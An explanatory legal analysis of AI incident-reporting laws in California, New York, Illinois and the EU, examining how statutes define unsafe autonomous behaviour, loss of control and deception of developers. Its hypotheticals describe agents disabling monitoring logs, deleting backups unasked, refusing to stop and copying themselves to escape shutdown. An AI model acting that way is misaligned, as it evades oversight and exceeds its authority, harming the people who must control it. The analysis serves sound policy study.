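# Defining an AI safety incident in law: unsafe autonomous behaviour and the duty to report

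## What a duty to report AI incidents consists of

A duty to report AI incidents legally requires a company that develops artificial intelligence to notify a named public authority, within a set time, when a defined kind of event involves one of its models. California's duty took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own version in the AI Act. The American laws apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, which legislators call frontier models, and to grave events such as deaths or a model's escape from its developer's control. The European law covers more models and more kinds of events. Airlines, drug manufacturers and operators of nuclear plants have long had comparable duties.

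### Why governments require reports

A developer's staff test its models before release, keep records of what the models did, and often hear first when a customer's product misbehaves. Officials otherwise have only published documents and press coverage. An incident report gives the state some of the developer's knowledge before the same failure does more harm. An authority that collects reports from several companies may also notice the same fault in more than one place.

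In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that the major developers already made a practice of publishing safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. It added that timely incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities emerged. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, described a Stanford group's study that gives these findings some support. Of the 13 AI companies studied, only three regularly produced incident reports. The Center for AI Safety stressed in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments need to hear of an incident early enough to intervene before it grows into a catastrophe.

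Under these laws, the public learns less about incidents than the authorities do. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so readers will not learn which model was involved. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a company to be candid, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the authority acted on the reports. Rishi Bommasani, a member of the Stanford group and a lead author of the state report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources.

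Unlike the scheduled disclosures in the same statutes, an incident report is due only when something has gone wrong, and someone must first decide that it has. The scheduled disclosure in SB 53 is a summary, normally sent every three months, of a large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The developer must send it to the Office of Emergency Services in addition to any incident reports.

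### The parts of a duty

A law that creates a reporting duty has to settle who must report, which events they must report, what they must know about the event before the duty begins, how quickly they must report, to whom, and what happens if they don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, creates a duty to report personal-data breaches. Suppose a thief steals a clinic's laptop with patient records on it. The clinic must report the theft because it is the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data, and because the theft is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The duty begins when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, and it then has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the national data-protection authority. If it fails to do so, the authority can fine it up to €10 million or 2 per cent of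 its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR has two refinements that bear on AI. The clinic does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, so it may not have to report if the laptop was strongly encrypted. A contractor that stores the clinic's records must tell the clinic of a breach without undue delay. This second rule provides for cases where the party that must notify the authority is not the one that sees the breach.

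The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same structure. It requires every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines by four alternative categories. Once a developer has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, it has 72 hours to notify both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A large developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, notes that reporting rules for data breaches and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure sometimes use the same 72-hour period.

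Lawyers call the event, together with the required state of knowledge, the trigger of the duty. The clock is the time allowed for reporting and the moment from which that time runs. A broad definition of the event achieves little if the duty starts only once the developer is certain, and a short clock achieves little if the developer can take months to decide that it has started. According to CSIS, Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 would let the developer decide whether and how to report incidents. That discretion would leave little of the duty, however well the other parts were drafted.

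### Models, agents and the people who run them

SB 53 essentially defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input what output to produce, where that output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is why several of these laws treat theft of the weights as reportable. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it without the developer seeing what it does.

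An agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Most hard cases about a model's own conduct concern agents, because when a model only returns text, a person has to act on it. An evaluation tests, under set conditions, what a model can do or tends to do. Testers sometimes design evaluations to provoke misconduct. A sandbox is a computing environment where a model can run code but, in principle, cannot reach any outside system.

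The developer is the company that trains the model. American and European drafters use "deploy" and "deployer" for different parties. In SB 53, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so the party that deploys is ordinarily the developer. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that screens loan applications with a purchased AI system is a deployer, and the company that developed the system and put it on the market is its "provider".

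The American state laws place no reporting duty on the bank, but they do apply to models that the developer has never released. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and SB 53 requires the state's reporting mechanism to cover whether an incident arose from internal use.

### The laws and whom they bind

The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, the Act's safety rules for general-purpose models bind any frontier AI company that has used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models as subject to the rules. A voluntary Code of Practice sets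 out how a company can comply, including how it should report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter; Meta declined to sign the Code and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. A separate article of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to report serious incidents.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have mainly imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, with some also for computing cluster operators and auditors. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be as dangerous. He then convened a working group, which recommended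 transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in a June 2025 report.

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, grew out of that report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "light-touch approach", narrower than its predecessor. But its drafters kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, which has the weakness that Newsom had pointed out. The Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, where it wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

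SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" frontier developers, which must also publish a safety framework and can face penalties. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, names only large developers, so a small one faces no fine for failing to report. New York and Illinois have followed the same pattern. Accounts of SB 53's scope often get it slightly wrong by leaving out small developers. CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, and CSIS describes its scope in much the same way.

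New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. She thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments brought in California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists two limits on scope that California's law lacks. The New York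 law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities insofar as they do academic research.

Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of California and New York. The main new requirement is that, from 2028, large developers must commission an independent audit every year.

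The European threshold of 10^25 operations may cover many more models than the American threshold of 10^26. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power behind notable models, which found three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count is probably low, since developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

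Congress could still change the American rules. At the end of November 2026 no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the shape of any federal effort on AI is still unclear and the states may move faster. SB 315 already provides for a federal regime. The state agency may designate federal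 rules that are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and audits, and a developer that meets them then counts as compliant in Illinois.

### Harm, behaviour or risk

The event that triggers a report is the hardest of the duty's six parts to draft. Drafters can define it by the harm done, as the EU AI Act does with its "serious incident", which covers death, serious injury, and serious damage to infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They can also define it by the model's behaviour, for example that it deceived its developer or acted without instructions. A third option is to define it by a change in risk, which covers events that make a disaster more likely or show that one was more likely than people had thought. SB 1047 combined behaviour with an increase in risk.

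The choice of definition determines which cases must be reported to an authority. Suppose that a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug and the patient dies. A definition by harm covers the death. A definition by behaviour probably does not, because the chatbot only answered a question badly, and a definition by risk does not either if such models were already known to make such mistakes. Suppose instead that a coding agent, in the middle of an ordinary task, switches off the logs its developer uses to monitor it. An engineer notices within the hour and turns them back on. Nobody is hurt, so a definition by harm requires no report, whereas a definition by behaviour can require one immediately. Under a definition by risk, the duty to report depends on whether the company attributes the episode to a badly written instruction or sees it as evidence that the model works around oversight.

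Of these triggers for reporting, harm is the easiest to establish, but the report comes after the damage, and proving that the model contributed may take months. Behaviour gives earlier warning, but agents often do small things that nobody asked for, so the law needs a threshold that excludes trivial incidents. A developer that does not monitor its models will also have nothing to report. Risk is closest to what legislators worry about, but assessing it requires a forecast from the company that has the most reason to understate it.

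The findings in SB 53 support more than one definition of an incident. One finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, which suits a definition by harm. Another describes it as a way for government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which can happen long before anybody is injured. The Legislature enacted a definition based mostly on harm, in which three of the four categories require death, injury or some other realised harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls. It requires no injury, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk (in outline, the risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The developer of the coding agent would therefore have to determine both what its model did and what that implied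 about catastrophic risk before it knew whether it had to report to the state.

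## Unsafe autonomous behaviour: the first attempt at a definition

On 7 February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. One kind of incident was a covered model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", if it did so "other than at the request of a user". Covered models were roughly what the later laws call frontier models.

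The other three kinds came closer to ordinary computer security. They were the theft, misuse, leak or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a hazardous capability, and the unauthorised use of such a capability. The bill defined a hazardous capability in terms of harms such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It did not define "autonomously", "sustained", "unsafe" or "user". The behaviour clause also did not refer to any of the listed harms, so a developer could rely only on the ordinary meaning of the clause's words.

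### How the wording changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. The table gives the main forms of the behaviour clause and the later New York wording. All four apply only if the model acts autonomously.

| Version | Behaviour covered | Required effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 7 February 2024 | A "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user requested | None |
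| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Any behaviour that no user requested | It "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used" |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Any behaviour that no user requested | The incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Any behaviour that no user requested | The incident gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |

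The condition about risk first appears in the text of 16 April 2024, by which time the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). One of the four rounds of amendment from 16 April to 5 June removed the words "a sustained sequence of unsafe". The two changes are connected, because once unrequested behaviour had to raise the risk of a catastrophe, the drafters had less need of the word "unsafe" to exclude harmless behaviour.

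The word "demonstrably" seems to have come from the Assembly. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that moved the condition about risk to the start of the definition, so that it applied to all four kinds of incident. The stated reason was to tidy the bill, which had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms" and defined each through the other. The committee redrafted it in terms of critical harm, which covered mass-casualty weapons, very damaging cyberattacks, grave crimes by a model acting autonomously, and other harms of comparable severity.

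The committee also wrote that an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might have escaped the bill, because its creator could as easily have used a knife. Under the bill, a capability had counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. That gap would have carried over into the incident definition of 5 June. In its explanation, the committee did not discuss the vagueness of "unsafe", which had already been removed, or say why it preferred "demonstrably" to "materially".

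New York's legislature adopted nearly the same list when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event, including a frontier model autonomously doing something no user requested. Those events counted only if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant, in broad terms, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

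### Vagueness, ambiguity and breadth

A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary, though critics of legal definitions often use the word to mean something else. "Sustained" is a vague term. An agent that misbehaves for six hours does so in a sustained way, and one that issues a single command does not, but no particular minute separates the two, and learning more about the facts would not reveal one.

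An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings. "User", for example, may mean a customer or anyone who gives the model an instruction. A court can remove most of the doubt by choosing one meaning. Breadth is how much a term covers, regardless of how clear it is. A duty to report every output of a model would have almost no borderline cases, but it would overwhelm the authority with reports.

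When the California drafters dropped "a sustained sequence of unsafe", they made the behaviour clause less vague but much broader, because "behavior" covers practically anything a model does. The condition about risk now determines which behaviour is excluded, so most of the vagueness is now in that condition.

The final text was also grammatically ambiguous. The definition the California Legislature passed covered an incident that raises the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of any of the following", followed by a list of events. The listed events may be the incident itself, as when a model acts unasked and this raises the risk. Or they may be the route by which the harm would later occur, in which case the model need not have done anything yet. If an engineer mistakenly gave a thousand agents permission to act without approval, and a colleague noticed before any of them used it,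 the behaviour clause would cover the mistake only on the second reading, although the clause on failed controls might cover it anyway. New York's drafters avoided the ambiguity by listing kinds of incident and stating the risk condition separately.

### Easy and hard cases for each element

The final bill defined artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which makes autonomy a matter of degree, but it set no level at which behaviour becomes autonomous. An agent that works through the night unsupervised and chooses each step itself acts autonomously on any reading. A chatbot that drafts a command for an engineer to check and run does not. The answer is less clear when a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, clicks "allow all" and goes to lunch, because the user has approved every action in advance but supervised none of them.

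The word "autonomously" is also ambiguous. It can mean without supervision, so that a scheduled agent which does exactly as instructed acts autonomously, or it can mean on the agent's own initiative, as when it takes on a task that nobody gave it. The second reading leaves the phrase "other than at the request of a user" with almost nothing to add, and courts usually avoid making part of a statute redundant, which favours the supervision reading. However, a developer's lawyer could have argued from the drafting history that "autonomously" means something other than limited supervision. In June the definition of critical harm also contained "autonomously". By August the legislature had replaced the word in that definition with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" but kept it in the definition of an incident, and courts often presume that different words in one statute have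 different meanings.

"Sustained sequence" covers an agent that spends an afternoon trying stolen passwords on one server after another, but not one that sends a single email to the wrong address. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the agent in the folder if it deletes ten thousand files with one command, or issues ten thousand commands in four seconds. Wiener's drafters presumably wanted to exclude isolated mistakes. But software acts so quickly that duration is a poor guide to severity, and a single command can take down a hospital's network. Without the phrase, the behaviour clause covered both serious and trivial single acts.

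"Unsafe" is harder to define, because whether an action is unsafe often depends on the circumstances. An agent that alters the chemical dosing at a water-treatment plant behaves unsafely, and one that puts file names into alphabetical order does not. Deleting files while tidying a folder could be either, depending on whether the folder holds holiday photographs or a ward's medication records, and whether there is a backup. The word is vague about how much danger is enough and ambiguous about the kind of danger. It can refer to a threat to life or a weakness in computer security, and AI companies also use it for offensive text.

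A court might have used the February bill's definition of hazardous capability to interpret "unsafe". But it could also have inferred that "unsafe" covered something less severe, because the clauses on failed controls and unauthorised use referred to hazardous capabilities and the behaviour clause did not. The developer would then have had to report behaviour that was bad but not close to catastrophic, with no guide to how bad it had to be.

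For agents, the most important question is whether a user requested the behaviour, because the behaviour clause covers only what a model does "other than at the request of a user". If someone asks an agent to summarise a report and the agent also sets up an account for itself on an outside server, no user requested the account. If someone asks an agent to break into a company's network and it does, the break-in falls outside the clause because a user requested it, though it may still be reportable as unauthorised use of the model.

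People usually give agents a goal, however, and leave the steps to them. Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill by a third, and it deletes the backups, which the manager never mentioned. If a request includes every step that serves the goal, the manager requested the deletion, and hardly anything an agent does in pursuit of its task could ever be reportable. But counting only the steps that the user named is not sensible either, because nearly everything an agent does would then be unrequested.

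The law on human agents has an intermediate rule that a court might have borrowed. An employee or other agent has authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A request to tidy a folder therefore authorises deleting duplicate files, but probably not the only copy of a contract. Whether it covers deleting the backups would depend on what a reasonable person would have thought the manager wanted. The rule is still vague in borderline cases, but it directs attention to the right facts. Its weakness is that it relies on what the agent reasonably understood, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a model.

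It is also unclear who counts as a user. A developer's own tester may instruct a model to try to escape from its sandbox. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, or another agent may send it a task. If a user is anyone who supplies an instruction, a hijacked agent is acting at the request of a user, and the developer has nothing to report under the behaviour clause. If only customers are users, the model's behaviour in the tester's experiment counts as unrequested. A model that runs an automated job inside the company may have no user at all, so everything it does would literally be "other than at the request of a user".

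Without "unsafe", the clause became broad enough to cover ordinary refusals. If someone instructs a model to write a threatening letter and it declines, its behaviour is not what the user requested, but developers train models to refuse in such cases, and they do so constantly. The February text excluded these refusals because declining to threaten someone is not unsafe. In the final text, only the condition about risk excluded them. An agent's refusal to stop when its operator tells it to would be harder to classify, because it bears on whether people can control the agent.

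"Demonstrably" qualifies the increase in risk. If an agent, unasked, gains control of the systems that run an electricity grid and keeps its access, engineers can show how the risk of a disaster has grown. Nobody can connect an agent's deletion of someone's photographs to mass casualties. The coding agent that switched off its developer's logs for an hour is a borderline case. The developer could not see what the agent did during that hour, so the risk rose slightly. The episode also reveals something about how the agent may behave later, which is the larger concern, but that risk may have been present before anyone noticed it.

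California's wording covered events that increase a risk, and it is doubtful whether an event that only reveals a risk qualifies. New York's wording suited the coding agent better, because an incident can be evidence of an increased risk without having caused the increase. But New York's text left open whether the increase was relative to the level of risk before the incident or the level the developer had previously assumed.

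Changing "materially" to "demonstrably" made the test depend on proof of an increase rather than its size. Read literally, the final text covered a tiny increase that someone could prove, but not a large one that nobody could. It was also unclear whether someone must already have demonstrated the increase or only be able to. If the demonstration must already exist, a developer that never analyses an episode has no incident to report.

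### Fair notice

Doubts of this kind can become a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law, and companies count as persons for this purpose. The Supreme Court has long held that due process includes fair notice, so a law must be clear enough that those it binds can tell what it requires and officials cannot simply choose whom to punish. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court struck down an Oklahoma statute that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid various rates, nobody could say where a locality ended, and a contractor who guessed wrong faced prosecution.

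The doctrine applies to vagueness, not to ambiguity, breadth or difficulty of proof. Courts ordinarily resolve ambiguity by choosing a meaning, and breadth by itself does not deprive anyone of notice. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that a statute is vague when it is unclear what fact the government must prove, not merely because that fact may be hard to establish. Whether an agent received a particular instruction is a question of proof, which logs may settle. But even complete logs would not settle whether deleting the backups was part of a request to save money, because that depends on what "request" means.

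The test is more lenient for businesses that face civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the ordinance. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and can ask the authorities what a rule means. It also reasoned that civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones, and that a vague law can be fairer if it applies only to those who act knowingly.

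This leniency has limits. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters, including a fine of about $1.24 million on ABC stations, because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy only after the broadcasts. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for going further in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). He pointed out that modern civil penalties are often harsher than criminal ones, and questioned why they should face a weaker test.

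The penalties in SB 1047 lend some support to his point. The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), capped the civil penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. Given the bill's $100 million threshold for newly trained models, the maximum penalty for a first failure to report would have been at least $10 million. But the penalty applied only to a violation that caused bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that misjudged a borderline incident with no consequences risked a court order but no civil penalty.

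Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a think tank's defence of SB 1047, overstated this limit. According to the article, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The enrolled text applied its condition to the penalty, not to the lawsuit as a whole, and bodily harm or property damage well short of "critical harm" would have met it.

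Courts recognise several cures for vagueness, including definition, and the bill made partial use of them. The final text defined critical harm in detail, which made the condition about risk fairly clear, except for the residual category of harms of "comparable severity". It did not define "autonomously", "behavior", "user" or "demonstrably". A law for specialists need not define a word that has a settled technical meaning, but AI engineers have no settled meaning for "autonomous" that a company could use to decide when to report.

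Another remedy is to require knowledge. Under SB 1047, the reporting deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident or had grounds for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. This protects a company that does not know what its model did, but gives much less protection to one that knows what happened and cannot tell whether it legally counts as an incident. Penalising only developers that deliberately concealed something they knew to be reportable would have answered the objection more fully, but careless developers would have escaped the penalty.

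Agency rules can also fill gaps in a statute. SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by 1 January 2027, which could have set out the developer's duties, including the duty to report, in more detail. But penalties could have applied to violations from 1 January 2026, a year before the guidance was due. The agency's power to make binding regulations covered computing thresholds and audits, but not the meaning of an incident. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. That would have tended to resolve doubts in favour of reporting, though a court might have hesitated to penalise a developer under an interpretation the developer could not have foreseen.

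A challenge to the whole definition would probably have failed, because the definition had many clear applications, it bound a small number of well-advised companies, and the penalties were civil. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal sentencing provision that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime, but it did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and SB 1047 concerned real incidents. The definition's weakness was that it required a rise in the probability of a harm that no AI model had yet caused, so developers had no past frequencies from which to estimate that probability. A company penalised over something like the coding agent would have had a respectable argument that it lacked notice in that case.

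Vagueness is also easier to tolerate in a reporting duty than in a prohibition. A company that is unsure whether a law prohibits its product may have to abandon the product to be safe, but if it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it can report it. Reporting is usually a modest burden on the company, although it may invite an investigation. The burden on the authority may be greater, because if developers report every doubtful episode, its staff must find the serious ones among them.

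### The critics and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce complained specifically about unclear drafting in another part of the bill, which required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. It called the exclusions from this requirement "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted". It also objected that developers had to claim an exemption before training, when they could not yet know whether the model would qualify. The Assembly committee largely accepted both points. It limited the definition of a shutdown to copies and modified versions under the developer's control, and it abolished the exemption.

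Other critics worried about breadth. *Guide to SB 1047*, a long commentary on the later text, reports a warning from the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy analyst Dean Ball that regulators, once they exist, look for more things to regulate. A reader of the commentary imagined a governor trying to use the law to shut down an image generator over a misleading picture. The definition of critical harm made that example far-fetched, since one picture is very unlikely to cause mass casualties. The concern about regulators applies even to a clearly worded law, but it is greater where a vague term gives officials room to extend their reach.

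The bill's defenders mostly answered that it demanded little. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they affected only the most expensive models and resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which supported the August amendments, described the bill as "light-touch" and pointed to the new limit on civil penalties. These are reasonable replies to a complaint about burden, but they don't help a developer decide whether the deleted backups are an incident. A defender could have added that the condition about risk excluded nearly all such episodes. That is true of most of the examples above, but it is least true of an agent that interferes with its own oversight, which is the kind of behaviour the clause was most needed to cover.

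Newsom vetoed the bill because it selected models by size and cost, not because it was vague, and his message did not discuss the incident definition. Vagueness mattered more in New York. Hochul's complaint about a lack of specificity concerned the RAISE Act's obligations in general, but the incident definition was among the provisions that changed. The amended Act no longer treats unrequested autonomous behaviour as a separate category, and uses the four categories of "critical safety incident" that California had adopted in SB 53.

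## Critical safety incident: loss of control and deception in the state laws

The definition that New York borrowed is in section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
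2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

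An event is an incident if it fits any one category. For weight theft and loss of control, a single injury is enough, even a minor one, but no other kind of damage counts. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft is not an incident until someone is hurt. An agent that escapes control causes an incident if it breaks a warehouse worker's wrist, but not if it only destroys $900 million worth of a bank's data.

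### Catastrophic risk

The other two categories depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

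- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded three sources of risk: information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value also does not count as loss of property. If an autonomous cyberattack costs a listed company $200 million in repairs and its market value then falls by $3 billion, the legal loss is $200 million.

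It is unclear how much harm the second category requires. Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent that could kill hundreds, but the device partly fails and three people die. The catastrophic risk was of more than 50 casualties, so on a literal reading it has not materialised and the three deaths are not reportable. A court could instead hold that the risk materialised when the terrorist released the agent, and that the deaths are harm resulting from it. This second reading fits the law's purpose better, although the literal one is closer to its wording.

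The phrase "single incident" raises a similar doubt. An agent that steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people takes $2 billion in all, but a developer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. An earlier draft addressed this by also covering a "scheme, or course of conduct".

### How the bill was narrowed

Two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show how the definition narrowed over the summer of 2025. The first, *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, gives the text of 8 July and the committee's amendments to it. The second, also titled *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, describes the text of 5 September, whose definition became law.

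| Element | Text of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable in itself | Reportable in itself | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without any finding about risk | Reportable without any finding about risk | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
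| First crossing of a danger threshold that the developer has set | Not covered | Reportable | Not covered |
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |

The July amendments mostly widened the definition. The threshold category would have required a developer to tell the state when a model first reached a level of capability or risk that the developer's own safety protocol treated as dangerous. By September the category was gone, and the harm and risk conditions had appeared in the other three rows.

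The September analysis says the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". One change it lists limits some incident categories to events that actually result in harm, but it does not name the group that asked for this. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. In July the Chamber of Progress had complained that companies might face investigation over what a model might enable rather than "what it has demonstrably done". That complaint is at least consistent with a harm requirement, but it was about catastrophic risk, not the list of incidents. The record supports at most the conclusion that industry opposition in general produced the narrowing and that Senator Wiener accepted it.

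Although the text had changed, the committee still wrote in September, as it had in July, that the reporting mechanism would help to identify and mitigate harms before they escalated into catastrophes. As an example of a critical incident to report to law enforcement, it gave a developer's discovery that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. Read literally, the enacted definition does not cover that discovery until the weapon harms somebody.

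### What counts as loss of control

None of the three state laws defines "loss of control". The Chamber of Progress warned in July that the bill's references to models evading human control lacked "clear technical criteria", but the Legislature did not add any.

California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute's words are unclear, but the September analysis would do little to settle what "loss of control" means. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report, it describes loss of control as cases where a model does harm while no human overseer directly controls it. Its first example is a program that learned to score more in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats than by winning. The program pursued the wrong goal, but no one had tried and failed to stop it.

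In a hypothetical case, an agent manages a hospital's infusion pumps, and a patient is injured on each of three nights. On Monday the agent works unsupervised, as the hospital intends, and sets one pump wrongly. On Tuesday a nurse presses the stop button, but a network fault blocks the command and the agent goes on adjusting doses. On Wednesday the agent reads an email about plans to switch it off, copies itself to another server and keeps running there.

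Wednesday's events count as loss of control on any plausible reading. Tuesday's probably do too, because the staff tried to control the agent and could not. The Legislature used the narrower word "evading" in the definition of catastrophic risk, which suggests it meant "loss" to cover cases where the model did nothing to escape.

Monday's error is the hardest to classify. It fits the committee's description, since no human had direct control of the agent. But the statute has another phrase for that situation, "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the Legislature did not use it in the loss-of-control category. "Loss" also implies that somebody first had control. If Monday's error counted, so would almost any injury caused by an agent that its owner had left to work alone. A court would more likely treat the error as a malfunction, although one could argue from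 the committee's wording that it was a loss of control.

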